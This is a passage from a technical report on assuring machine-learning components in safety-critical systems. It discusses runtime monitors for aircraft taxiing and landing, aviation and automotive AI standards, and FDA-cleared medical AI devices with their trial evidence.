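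Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team at Berkeley simulated 30-second stretches of taxiing under varied conditions, such as different starting positions and times of day. Under some conditions the aircraft left the runway.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presented a version by Collins Aerospace that puts monitors around the network. Three of them estimate the distance from the centre line without machine learning:

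| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that the GPS receiver reports | By preference |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and its result helps determine when normal taxiing can resume.

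To test the arrangement, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases, and Cofer claims that the architecture maintained safety despite the defects. The slides do not include the number of runs, missed errors or false alarms. The tests also used badly trained networks, whose large and frequent errors are easier to catch than the rare errors of a good network.

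The monitors work because other instruments can measure the aircraft's position. But the aircraft hardly needs the network while GPS is available and more accurate. The network becomes more useful when GPS fails, but the monitoring also gets worse then. If the painted line is hidden too, only the inertial estimate remains, and it drifts quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 1.5 metres, Boeing's whole tolerance, in about 17 seconds.

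*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later system in which a learned planner steers around other aircraft and moving weather. The monitor predicts the paths of the aircraft and the intruder, and switches to a conventional backup planner if the network's plan would bring them too close. The team demonstrated this with a Boeing test aircraft, and again included a deliberately defective network. The backup was needed because formal verification had found that the network did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The slides again report no rates.

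NASA has flown a similar arrangement on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes a function that assesses risk in flight and can carry out a contingency plan independently of the unassured autopilot. Ancel does not describe the autopilot as using machine learning.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can also check whether the network is working in the conditions it was designed for. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at DLR, in which a drone stood in for an air taxi. A network searched images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, using mannequins in place of people. The network's design domain was an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, all of which conventional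 instruments can check.

The team made 12 flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to detect. Across all the labelled images, the network detected 51 per cent of the objects, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. When the team excluded images from outside the design domain, these figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent.

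The size of the improvement depends on how the team planned the flights, because six of the 12 deliberately broke a limit. An operator who rarely left the domain would gain much less. The network also missed 13 per cent of objects while every limit was satisfied, which matters more for safety than the size of the improvement. The monitor cannot catch these misses, because altitude, speed and angle do not show whether someone is on the landing site. The trial also did not include the independent hardware that certification would require.

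For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a stand-in for contrast) barely changed. The share of pixels that lay on edges never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so a threshold between those values would have perfectly separated the images taken with tape from those taken without it. But the test covered only one flight and one fault, and blur removes edges almost by definition. The check would not flag a sharp picture of a person in unfamiliar clothes.

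More general out-of-distribution detectors have a mixed record. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained to estimate how probable an image is could assign higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the images of everyday objects they were trained on. In OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, detectors did much better on images clearly unrelated to the training data than on new kinds of object that resembled familiar ones. They also struggled when familiar objects appeared in new conditions, which a car meets whenever the weather changes.

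Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the mistakes that networks make on ordinary images. It would also reject many unusual images that networks get right, just as SMIRK's input check rejected real people.

### When the monitor also has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby, who also devised Assurance 2.0, give the fullest defence of relying on the surrounding system. They argue that critical components require near-complete understanding, and that nobody can achieve this for machine learning. Developers should therefore, in their view, trust learned components as little as possible and guard them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. They call this the dependability perspective, and contrast it with attempts to make the learned component itself trustworthy. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object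 that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when they think it should move the other way.

The main difficulty, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, is that a guard often needs to perceive the world as well. A conventional program can easily check that a planned path avoids every pedestrian on a list, but it cannot tell whether the list is missing someone. To confirm that no pedestrian is present, the car needs another perception system, which will probably use machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of the system's model of its surroundings if learned perception built it. They conclude that such systems need both some trust in the learned parts and as much diversity and layered defence as possible.

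A monitor can use simpler sensing for some of its checks. A laser scanner can detect something solid in the car's path without recognising it as a person, and ordinary geometry is enough to process the result. But the scanner may also register spray or a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle, and it cannot be used to predict whether a person on the pavement is about to step out.

A runway's known geometry allows a better check during landing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method in which GPS receivers compare signals from more satellites than they need. A network locates points on the runway in the camera image and estimates how uncertain each location is. Four runway corners, for example, give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no position and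 orientation fit all the points to within their estimated uncertainty, at least one point is wrong. The check would miss an error that moves all the points consistently, such as mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the right one. Pedestrian detection can't be checked this way because pedestrians have no fixed shape or known position.

### False alarms and missing fallbacks

Every false alarm switches control to the fallback unnecessarily, and the fallback has its own risks. Suppose the component makes one error in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the monitor also raises a false alarm every ten hours, and one switch to the fallback in 10,000 ends in an accident, then false alarms cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the rate of undetected errors. Making the monitor more sensitive would catch more errors but could make the system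 more dangerous overall.

One false alarm in ten hours is also a demanding target, because at ten images a second the monitor may wrongly reject only one image in 360,000. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the monitor acts, but this delays the response to a real error, so the monitor must leave a larger safety margin.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback. The DLR air taxi could hover, try again or fly to another landing site. Torens and colleagues point out that these options can run out, and that an attacker could exploit this by triggering false detections at several sites at once. An aircraft that halts while taxiing avoids running off the edge, but on an active runway it may be in the way of a landing aircraft. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind.

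Some fallbacks are acceptable only because nobody is on board, and an air taxi with passengers cannot use them. In an example that DLR contributed to ASTM F3269, an uncrewed cargo aircraft ends its flight if it crosses a virtual boundary, so that it comes down before reaching a populated area.

Another example in the standard, from an FAA specialist, relies on a pilot as a second fallback behind the automatic one. The US Air Force did something similar with the X-62A, an experimental fighter that flew dogfights under the control of machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots on board could disengage the system independently and never had to do so in the dogfights. Pilots can handle situations that no monitor's designer foresaw. But because they never intervened, the dogfights don't show how quickly they would have caught a dangerous error. Aircraft meant to fly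 without a pilot also can't use this fallback.

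## What new standards require and what reviews of practice have found

A developer may have proofs, test results and a monitor but not know which of them an authority will accept. Standards normally specify this, and industry committees and regulators have been writing new ones for learned components since 2019. Over the same period, researchers have reviewed the published methods and the older standards to find out what is missing.

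### Reviews of methods and standards

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases for *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, looking for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined terms for machine learning, safety and certification. They kept 217 papers published between January 2015 and September 2020 and sorted them into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and direct proposals for certification. DEEL, the programme behind Delseny and colleagues' white paper, also supported this review.

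Tambon and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied these topics separately, on a narrow range of datasets and models. This is a practical weakness because a single component needs several of the properties at once, and improving one can damage another, as when tuning a network for robustness lowers its accuracy. They concluded that no method of certifying such systems yet existed. They reviewed published research on transport, so they could have missed companies' unpublished work. They also left out hardware as a source of error, so their review provides little evidence about whether a result still holds on a flight computer.

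In *ML meets aerospace*, a later review of proposed uses of machine learning in aviation, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found 246 articles and read 70 in detail. Flight management accounted for 39 per cent of the applications, predictive maintenance for 34, security and surveillance for 23, and air traffic management for 4. When they plotted each application's criticality against the complexity of its method, computer vision applications clustered high on both. They classed only three applications as hazardous. They suggest starting with simple methods in low-criticality functions, and using complex methods in such functions to try out new forms of assurance. They add that the easiest applications to certify may not be worth the cost of certification.

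Both this review and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examined how existing aviation standards apply to machine learning and found the same mismatches that the French working group had described. The SAE document is a statement of concerns by the committee now drafting a new standard.

NASA's 2024 report by Agogino and colleagues describes evidence that could fill these gaps. It defines evidence as a product of development, such as a test log, together with a verifiable statement of fact. Developers would have to supply performance results while developing the model, once it is finished, and after converting it into a program that runs on the aircraft. They would also have to provide evidence about the requirements, the data, the model's complexity and the choice of algorithm. Evidence about the choice of algorithm gives an assessor a reason to ask why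 a developer used a deep network when a small decision tree would be adequate.

The NASA team left for a future revision the question of how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. A developer could learn from their report that an assessor will want test results on the converted model, but not whether 10,000 images would be enough at level C.

### Precedents among certified techniques

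Aviation already relies on some techniques that nobody can verify completely. Delseny and colleagues considered three of them as possible precedents and found each hard to transfer to machine learning.

One is the Kalman filter, which estimates a quantity such as an aircraft's position by combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. For a single quantity, with prediction $x_p$ and measurement $z$, the estimate is

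$$\hat{x} = x_p + K(z - x_p), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of the two errors. If the prediction is 100 metres with a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement is 106 metres with a standard deviation of 4, then $K$ is 0.36 and the estimate is about 102.2 metres, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Like a learned component, the filter is right only statistically, and engineers often tune its noise settings on recorded data. But it has few settings and each has a physical meaning. The engineer also writes down how the aircraft moves, and the theory predicts how large the errors should be, so measurements that keep straying too far from the predictions reveal a wrong assumption. A pedestrian detector has no written model of pedestrians to check in this way. Gaussian processes come closer, since their error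 bars also follow from stated assumptions.

Another precedent is the estimate of a program's longest running time. Flight software has to finish each calculation within a fixed slot, but on a modern processor the time depends on what the processor did just before, and nobody can measure every case. Engineers may calculate an upper limit from the code and a model of the processor, or measure many runs and add a margin. If the longest run took 8 milliseconds, a margin of 20 per cent gives 9.6, which fits a slot of 10. A margin works here because time is a single number, only lateness is dangerous, and a simple timer can catch an overrun. Developers can likewise add a few metres to the output of the braking-distance estimator, but they can't add a comparable margin to the output "no pedestrian".

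Complex processors are the third. An aircraft maker buys a chip with a vast number of transistors and never sees its full design, so the chip is a black box in much the same sense as a neural network. Confidence in it comes partly from service experience, since other customers have run the same chip for millions of hours and its manufacturer publishes a list of known faults. A manual also defines the correct result of every instruction. A learned component usually serves one product, has no such manual, and becomes a different component each time its developers retrain it.

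### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

EASA has gone furthest in writing new practice. Its guidance builds on the W-shaped process from its studies with Daedalean, one of which, *CoDANN II* (2021), includes a diagram that names the steps. Suppose a company is developing a camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway in daylight. The invented figures below show what happens to one requirement as it goes through the process.

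1. Engineers set the requirements for the whole system. A safety assessment finds that wrong guidance would have major effects, which normally means level C.
2. They allocate requirements to the learned component. It must find the runway on at least 999 approaches in 1,000. Its operational design domain covers 20 named runways, each dry, wet or snowy, with the sun in any of four positions.
3. In data management, they turn this domain into requirements for images. There are 240 combinations of runway, surface and sun, and each needs enough examples. They label the images and divide them into separate sets, keeping all the images from one approach in the same set.
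4. In learning process management, they choose the type of model, the loss function and the pass mark before training starts, and record their reasons.
5. They train the model.
6. In learning process verification, they run the trained model on approaches it has never seen. If it gets 3,000 independent and representative approaches right, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000.
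7. In implementation, they convert the model for the flight computer, perhaps by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32.
8. They verify the converted model on that computer and integrate it into the system. If it now misses two of the 3,000 approaches, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 2.1 in 1,000 and they can no longer claim to meet the requirement.
9. Someone independent checks the data and the learning. This person might discover that two approaches filmed minutes apart ended up in different sets.
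10. The team verifies the component's requirements, and then those of the whole system, for instance in flight tests with pilots.

The first two steps and the last are ordinary engineering. Most of the new work is in the steps between, and much of it depends on how well the team described the domain in step 2. If nobody thought of low sun reflecting off wet tarmac, no later step would require the team to collect images of it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deriving the domain from EASA's objectives. For an airborne collision avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use, which helps but cannot establish that the description is complete.

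A developer can also take the model-choice route within this process by choosing a monotone network or a decision tree at step 4. The rest of the process stays much the same, except that a proof may replace some of the testing in steps 6 and 8. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA observes that aviation's safety requirements are pushing some applicants towards "knowledge-based AI", which reasons from rules and facts that people have written down. EASA does not give the number of applicants, and says that most proposals still use learning. EASA's observation suggests that some companies are choosing a different technique because the practice route is difficult.

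### One system judged by two frameworks

Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's guidance and the FAA-supported Overarching Properties to their own system, ADIMA, which identifies a device connected to an aircraft's electronics by measuring its voltage at several currents. An autoencoder rejects unfamiliar devices, and a small classifier then names the rest, which in the trial were coloured LEDs. The researchers considered two uses, cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. In their safety assessment, mistaking another device for a light could start a fire, which they classed as catastrophic.

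The researchers report that ADIMA complied with EASA's development process and met key objectives. Many of the other objectives did not apply, because EASA had written them for systems that work with people. When the researchers then argued for the same system under the Overarching Properties, they uncovered several defeaters in the machine learning that complying with EASA's process had not settled. No authority took part in either exercise, so the trial does not show whether a certifier would have found the same problems or accepted the system anyway.

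ADIMA's task also looks simple enough to solve by choosing an analysable model. An engineer could list the permitted voltage range for each LED at each current, and an assessor could check the list by reading it. This would work if the ranges for different colours rarely overlap. Neither framework requires developers to try the simpler solution first.

### Where EASA's rules stand

The concept paper is guidance for early applicants and has no legal force. The second issue, which EASA published in March 2024, covers two levels of AI. Level 1 assists people, and level 2 works alongside them and may act under their oversight. According to a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal would add level 3, in which the system may operate with little or no human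 intervention. It would also cover reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes the knowledge-based approaches that some applicants had turned to.

Applicants still have to work from guidance and a draft, because EASA has not finished its binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with or without labels, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, but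 that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

EASA intends the assurance effort to match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. It applies the same idea to the AI tools that engineers use on the ground. If someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool itself may not need qualification. The argument for the ACAS Xu safety nets is similar.

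### The joint aviation standard

EASA and the FAA both expect industry to supply much of the detail. The most important document for this is a joint standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, describes the standard's seventh draft. The draft applies only to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers apply the new standard to this unit and existing standards to everything around it.

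Developers also may not use the draft for a learned item that needs a level above C, or the equivalent in air traffic control equipment. The committee chose this limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. However, the limit applies to the item and not necessarily to the function it supports. The aviation guidelines in ARP4754A allow a level A function to combine one part at level A with an independent part at level C. A learned component could therefore contribute to a level A function if a conventional level A part can keep the aircraft safe without it. Designers of runtime monitors already favour this arrangement.

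The committee takes what it calls a performance-based approach. A deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and "correct" has to mean that its errors stay below an agreed threshold. The threshold comes from the system's requirements, so the standard need not contain one. This definition suits a component that will always make some mistakes, but it relies heavily on measuring them. Even at level C, demonstrating the usual limit by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours. The ceiling therefore excludes claims that are infeasible to test, but some of the claims it allows would still take a very long time to test unless a monitor catches most of the errors.

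Agreement has been slow. The committee began work in 2019, and SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to hold a second ballot in March 2026 and publish the standard that June, but it missed the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish a report in June 2027 on use cases that would show developers how to apply the standard, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

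### The FAA and the Overarching Properties

Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as bottom-up, in which the agency gains experience with individual applicants before writing general guidance and holds meetings where engineers present their attempts. EASA, by contrast, publishes objectives first and refines them as applicants use them on less critical systems. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also favours gradual introduction, and distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

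The Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) fit this approach because they let the applicant choose the method. The applicant breaks each property into narrower claims until a document, proof or test result supports every remaining claim. For the runway component, the argument for intent would have to show that the 20 runways and the listed conditions cover how airlines will use the system. The argument for correctness could cite the 3,000 approaches. For innocuity, the applicant would have to explain what the network does when the camera shows something outside its defined task, such as a straight road beside the airport.

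This freedom should help developers who choose analysable models. A developer who has proved that an estimate always rises with speed can use the proof to directly support a claim about correctness, without first showing that the proof meets an objective written for neural networks. But the freedom also makes the outcome harder to predict. Tambon and colleagues pointed out that the properties have no checklist of criteria, which complicates their use in practice, and they saw little sign in 2021 that industry had adopted them widely. Two applicants with similar evidence could also build different arguments and get different answers.

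Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both the FAA and EASA as still working out how to adapt existing safety standards.

### Cars, general safety standards and the AI Act

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a document dedicated to AI in road vehicles. Tambon and colleagues reviewed the two older car standards and found that ISO 26262 did not account for the peculiarities of machine learning, and that ISO 21448 had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to be used alongside both, and adds a safety life cycle for AI components, with requirements for datasets, an assurance argument, and monitoring after the car goes on sale. Carmakers still have to derive acceptable error rates for their own functions.

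The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety equipment more generally. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. They are insufficient for class II, but developers can identify other methods that establish the properties they need. Class III technology has no known methods of this kind. A small decision tree could plausibly belong to class I, while a deep pedestrian detector would belong to class II at best. This report comes closest of all these documents to the model-choice route, because a developer who picks a simpler technique can end up in a class with an established way to demonstrate safety. But the report is informative, meaning that it sets no mandatory requirements.

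The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk AI systems of any technical type. It requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and accuracy and robustness to be "appropriate", without specifying how accurate a system must be. The main duties for these systems were due to start in 2026 and 2027, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act leaves aircraft, cars and trains under their own legislation, but lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they amend that legislation, which is why EASA is writing separate aviation rules.

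The documents differ most in which components they let in.

| Document | Types of model covered | Numerical limits | Treatment of critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, second issue | Machine learning, including deep learning | No general error limit | Objectives vary with risk |
| ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft | Supervised learning, frozen before use | Come from the system's requirements | No learned item above level C |
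| Overarching Properties | Any | None | No fixed ceiling |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | No general error limit | Builds on the existing car standards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any, sorted into three classes | None | Depends on how the system uses the AI |
| EU AI Act | Any | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" | Extra duties for high-risk uses |

None of these documents requires an analysable model, so the regulators and committees have largely followed the French group's advice not to prescribe a technique. The joint aviation standard restricts how a component may learn, but the restriction concerns training and allows deep networks as well as decision trees. The lack of general error limits is also reasonable, because tolerable error rates vary by use, but it means each applicant has to propose a limit and persuade an assessor to accept it.

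### Objectives that nobody knows how to meet

Regulators distinguish objectives, which applicants must meet, from means of compliance, which are accepted ways to meet them. Decades of practice with conventional software have produced a means of compliance for nearly every objective. For learned components, EASA has published objectives ahead of the methods for meeting them. Its concept paper includes anticipated means of compliance only "where practicable", and Luettig and colleagues found that it lacked detailed guidelines for satisfying the objectives. The clearest case is the request for quantified generalisation guarantees, because EASA's own MLEAP project found the available bounds inconclusive for deep networks.

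EASA warns applicants that following the paper does not guarantee approval, and it expects to fill the gaps from research, discussions in certification projects and the joint industry standard. But the standard is late, and a company may hesitate to start a certification project before it knows what the authority will accept. The first projects will most likely be for level D functions, where evidence costs the least to produce and a mistake does the least harm. Experience from them will help with questions such as how to review a dataset or check a converted model. It will be less useful for level A functions, where the unsolved problem is how to show that errors are rare enough.

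## Learned components in approved medical devices

Medical regulators have already allowed many devices with learned components into use, while aviation's committees are still drafting a standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that use AI. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and reports that none of these devices uses generative AI.

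The FDA's list goes back to 1995, so some of the devices on it use older and simpler techniques than deep networks. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive. Most of the devices work on medical images. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study of 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5 per cent of them. Radiology, cardiovascular medicine and neurology together accounted for 90.6 per cent.

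### Equivalence to an earlier device

Medical devices can reach the American market by several routes. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted how many of the 903 devices listed as of August 2024 had taken each route.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 (97.1%) |
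| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate and nothing comparable exists | Safety and effectiveness, from the device's own evidence | 22 (2.4%) |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 2 (0.2%) |

(The other two devices were exempt from 510(k) clearance.)

In a 510(k) submission, the new device must have the same intended use as an earlier device, called the predicate. If it works differently, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Clinical testing is not required. For example, the maker of a network that marks possible tumours on chest scans might run it on a few hundred stored scans and show that it finds about as many tumours as the predicate, with no more false alarms.

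Substantial equivalence compares a new device with an existing one, its predicate, often on a sample of cases. A proof, by contrast, concerns one model and covers every input in a stated set. Substantial equivalence can be used for any type of model, including one that nobody can analyse, but the conclusion depends on how good the predicate was. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Torleif Lunde (2026) argues that gaps in the evidence pass down chains of predicates. Small losses in performance can also add up. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the fifth successor of a device with 90 per cent sensitivity might have only 80 per cent. Windecker and colleagues add that a manufacturer may use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

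### A device that decides without a doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system it had allowed to work without a clinician reading the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A clinic photographs each eye twice and uploads the pictures. Retinal Physician reports that the software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. The maker, IDx, had no predicate (a similar device already legally on the market) to compare the system with, so it used the De Novo route and had to supply its own clinical evidence.

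*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes both the design and the trial. Separate detectors, most of them convolutional neural networks, search for signs that eye doctors already use, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. A second learned model combines their outputs into a decision. This makes the design easier to inspect than a single network that maps pixels directly to a diagnosis, but each detector is still opaque, and nobody proved anything about its behaviour.

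The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and operated the system. Specialist photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and three experts graded them without seeing the software's answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software so that the company could not alter it. These were the results for the 819 people with both a grading and an answer from the software:

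| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software detected 87.4 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5 per cent of people without it (its specificity). The published headline figures, 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, come from a statistical model that corrects specificity for the team's deliberate recruitment of people with poorly controlled diabetes. The software found 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight.

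Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. For sensitivity, only the point estimate exceeded the goal. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true value could be below 85 per cent. The formal test of sensitivity used a lower threshold of 75 per cent, which the system passed comfortably. It still passed when the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40 people without a usable grading, which reduced sensitivity to 80.7 per cent.

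An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory dataset, where the experts judged the same pictures as the software. In the trial, the experts saw more than twice as much of the retina, and novices took the software's pictures. The ten-point drop therefore came mostly from a stricter reference and a realistic setting, and a developer who tested only on stored images would have missed it. The system still compares well with ophthalmologists examining eyes directly, who in earlier studies detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases by the same grading standard, although on different patients.

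The trial could be small because a high error rate was acceptable. Its designers calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without. If the limit had been one missed case in 1,000, the rule for failure-free tests would have required 3,000 people with the disease and no misses, or about 12,600 participants at the trial's rate of disease. A limit of one in a million would have required about 12.6 million participants.

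Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the decision and the rule that the agency wrote for later devices of the same kind. Their makers must do the following:

- Report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, with confidence intervals.
- Test the device under the expected conditions of use, and measure how results vary between users and cameras.
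- Justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent.
- Train operators to take good pictures, and test whether the training works.
- Describe the algorithm fully and analyse the hazards.

For the second requirement, IDx repeated the examination of 24 people with different operators and cameras, and the results agreed 99.6 per cent of the time. The rule does not require a proof about the model or restrict its type. According to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, later makers can use IDx-DR as a predicate. The rule still requires clinical data from them, so a claim of equivalence is much stronger for these devices than for devices in classes without such a rule.

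### A randomised trial with radiologists

A diagnostic accuracy study does not show whether patients fare better when a clinic adopts the software. The MASAI trial in Sweden came closer by randomly assigning women to breast screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results.

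The trial randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

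| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers aimed to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this aim. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference, 82 cases against 93, could easily be due to chance. The reduction in radiologists' reading workload, 44 per cent, is clearer.

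The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78 per cent. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have harmed the patient. However, Gommers and colleagues found that the gain held for invasive cancers, which are more dangerous, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

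The effect of a device on rare outcomes is hard to estimate precisely, even in a very large trial. MASAI included more than 100,000 women but recorded only 175 interval cancers, too few to distinguish a reduction of a third from an increase of a sixth.

### Changing a model after clearance

The MASAI randomised trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was almost unchanged, going from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. Version 2.1 looks better, but it was not the version tested in the trial.

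Makers have usually had to return to the FDA with every significant change. IDx's first submission included a protocol that defined how large a change would require a new 510(k) submission. The FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR through a new 510(k) in June 2022, after 269 days. For a successor that uses a cheaper handheld camera, the company ran another prospective study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

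In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025, which IntuitionLabs describes as a shift towards overseeing a device throughout its life. A plan has three parts. Suppose the maker of a retinal screening system wants to support a second camera (the figures are invented):

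1. **Description of modifications.** The maker will retrain the detectors on pictures from the new camera. The intended patients, the disease and the two possible results will stay the same.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker will collect pictures from 800 new patients at five clinics, keep them out of training and have experts grade them. It will release the new version only if the lower confidence limits are at least 80 per cent for sensitivity and 85 per cent for specificity, and if results on the old camera fall by no more than two points. The protocol also covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model and deliver the update.
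3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the change. Retraining could make the software worse on the old camera, for example, which is why the protocol repeats the old test.

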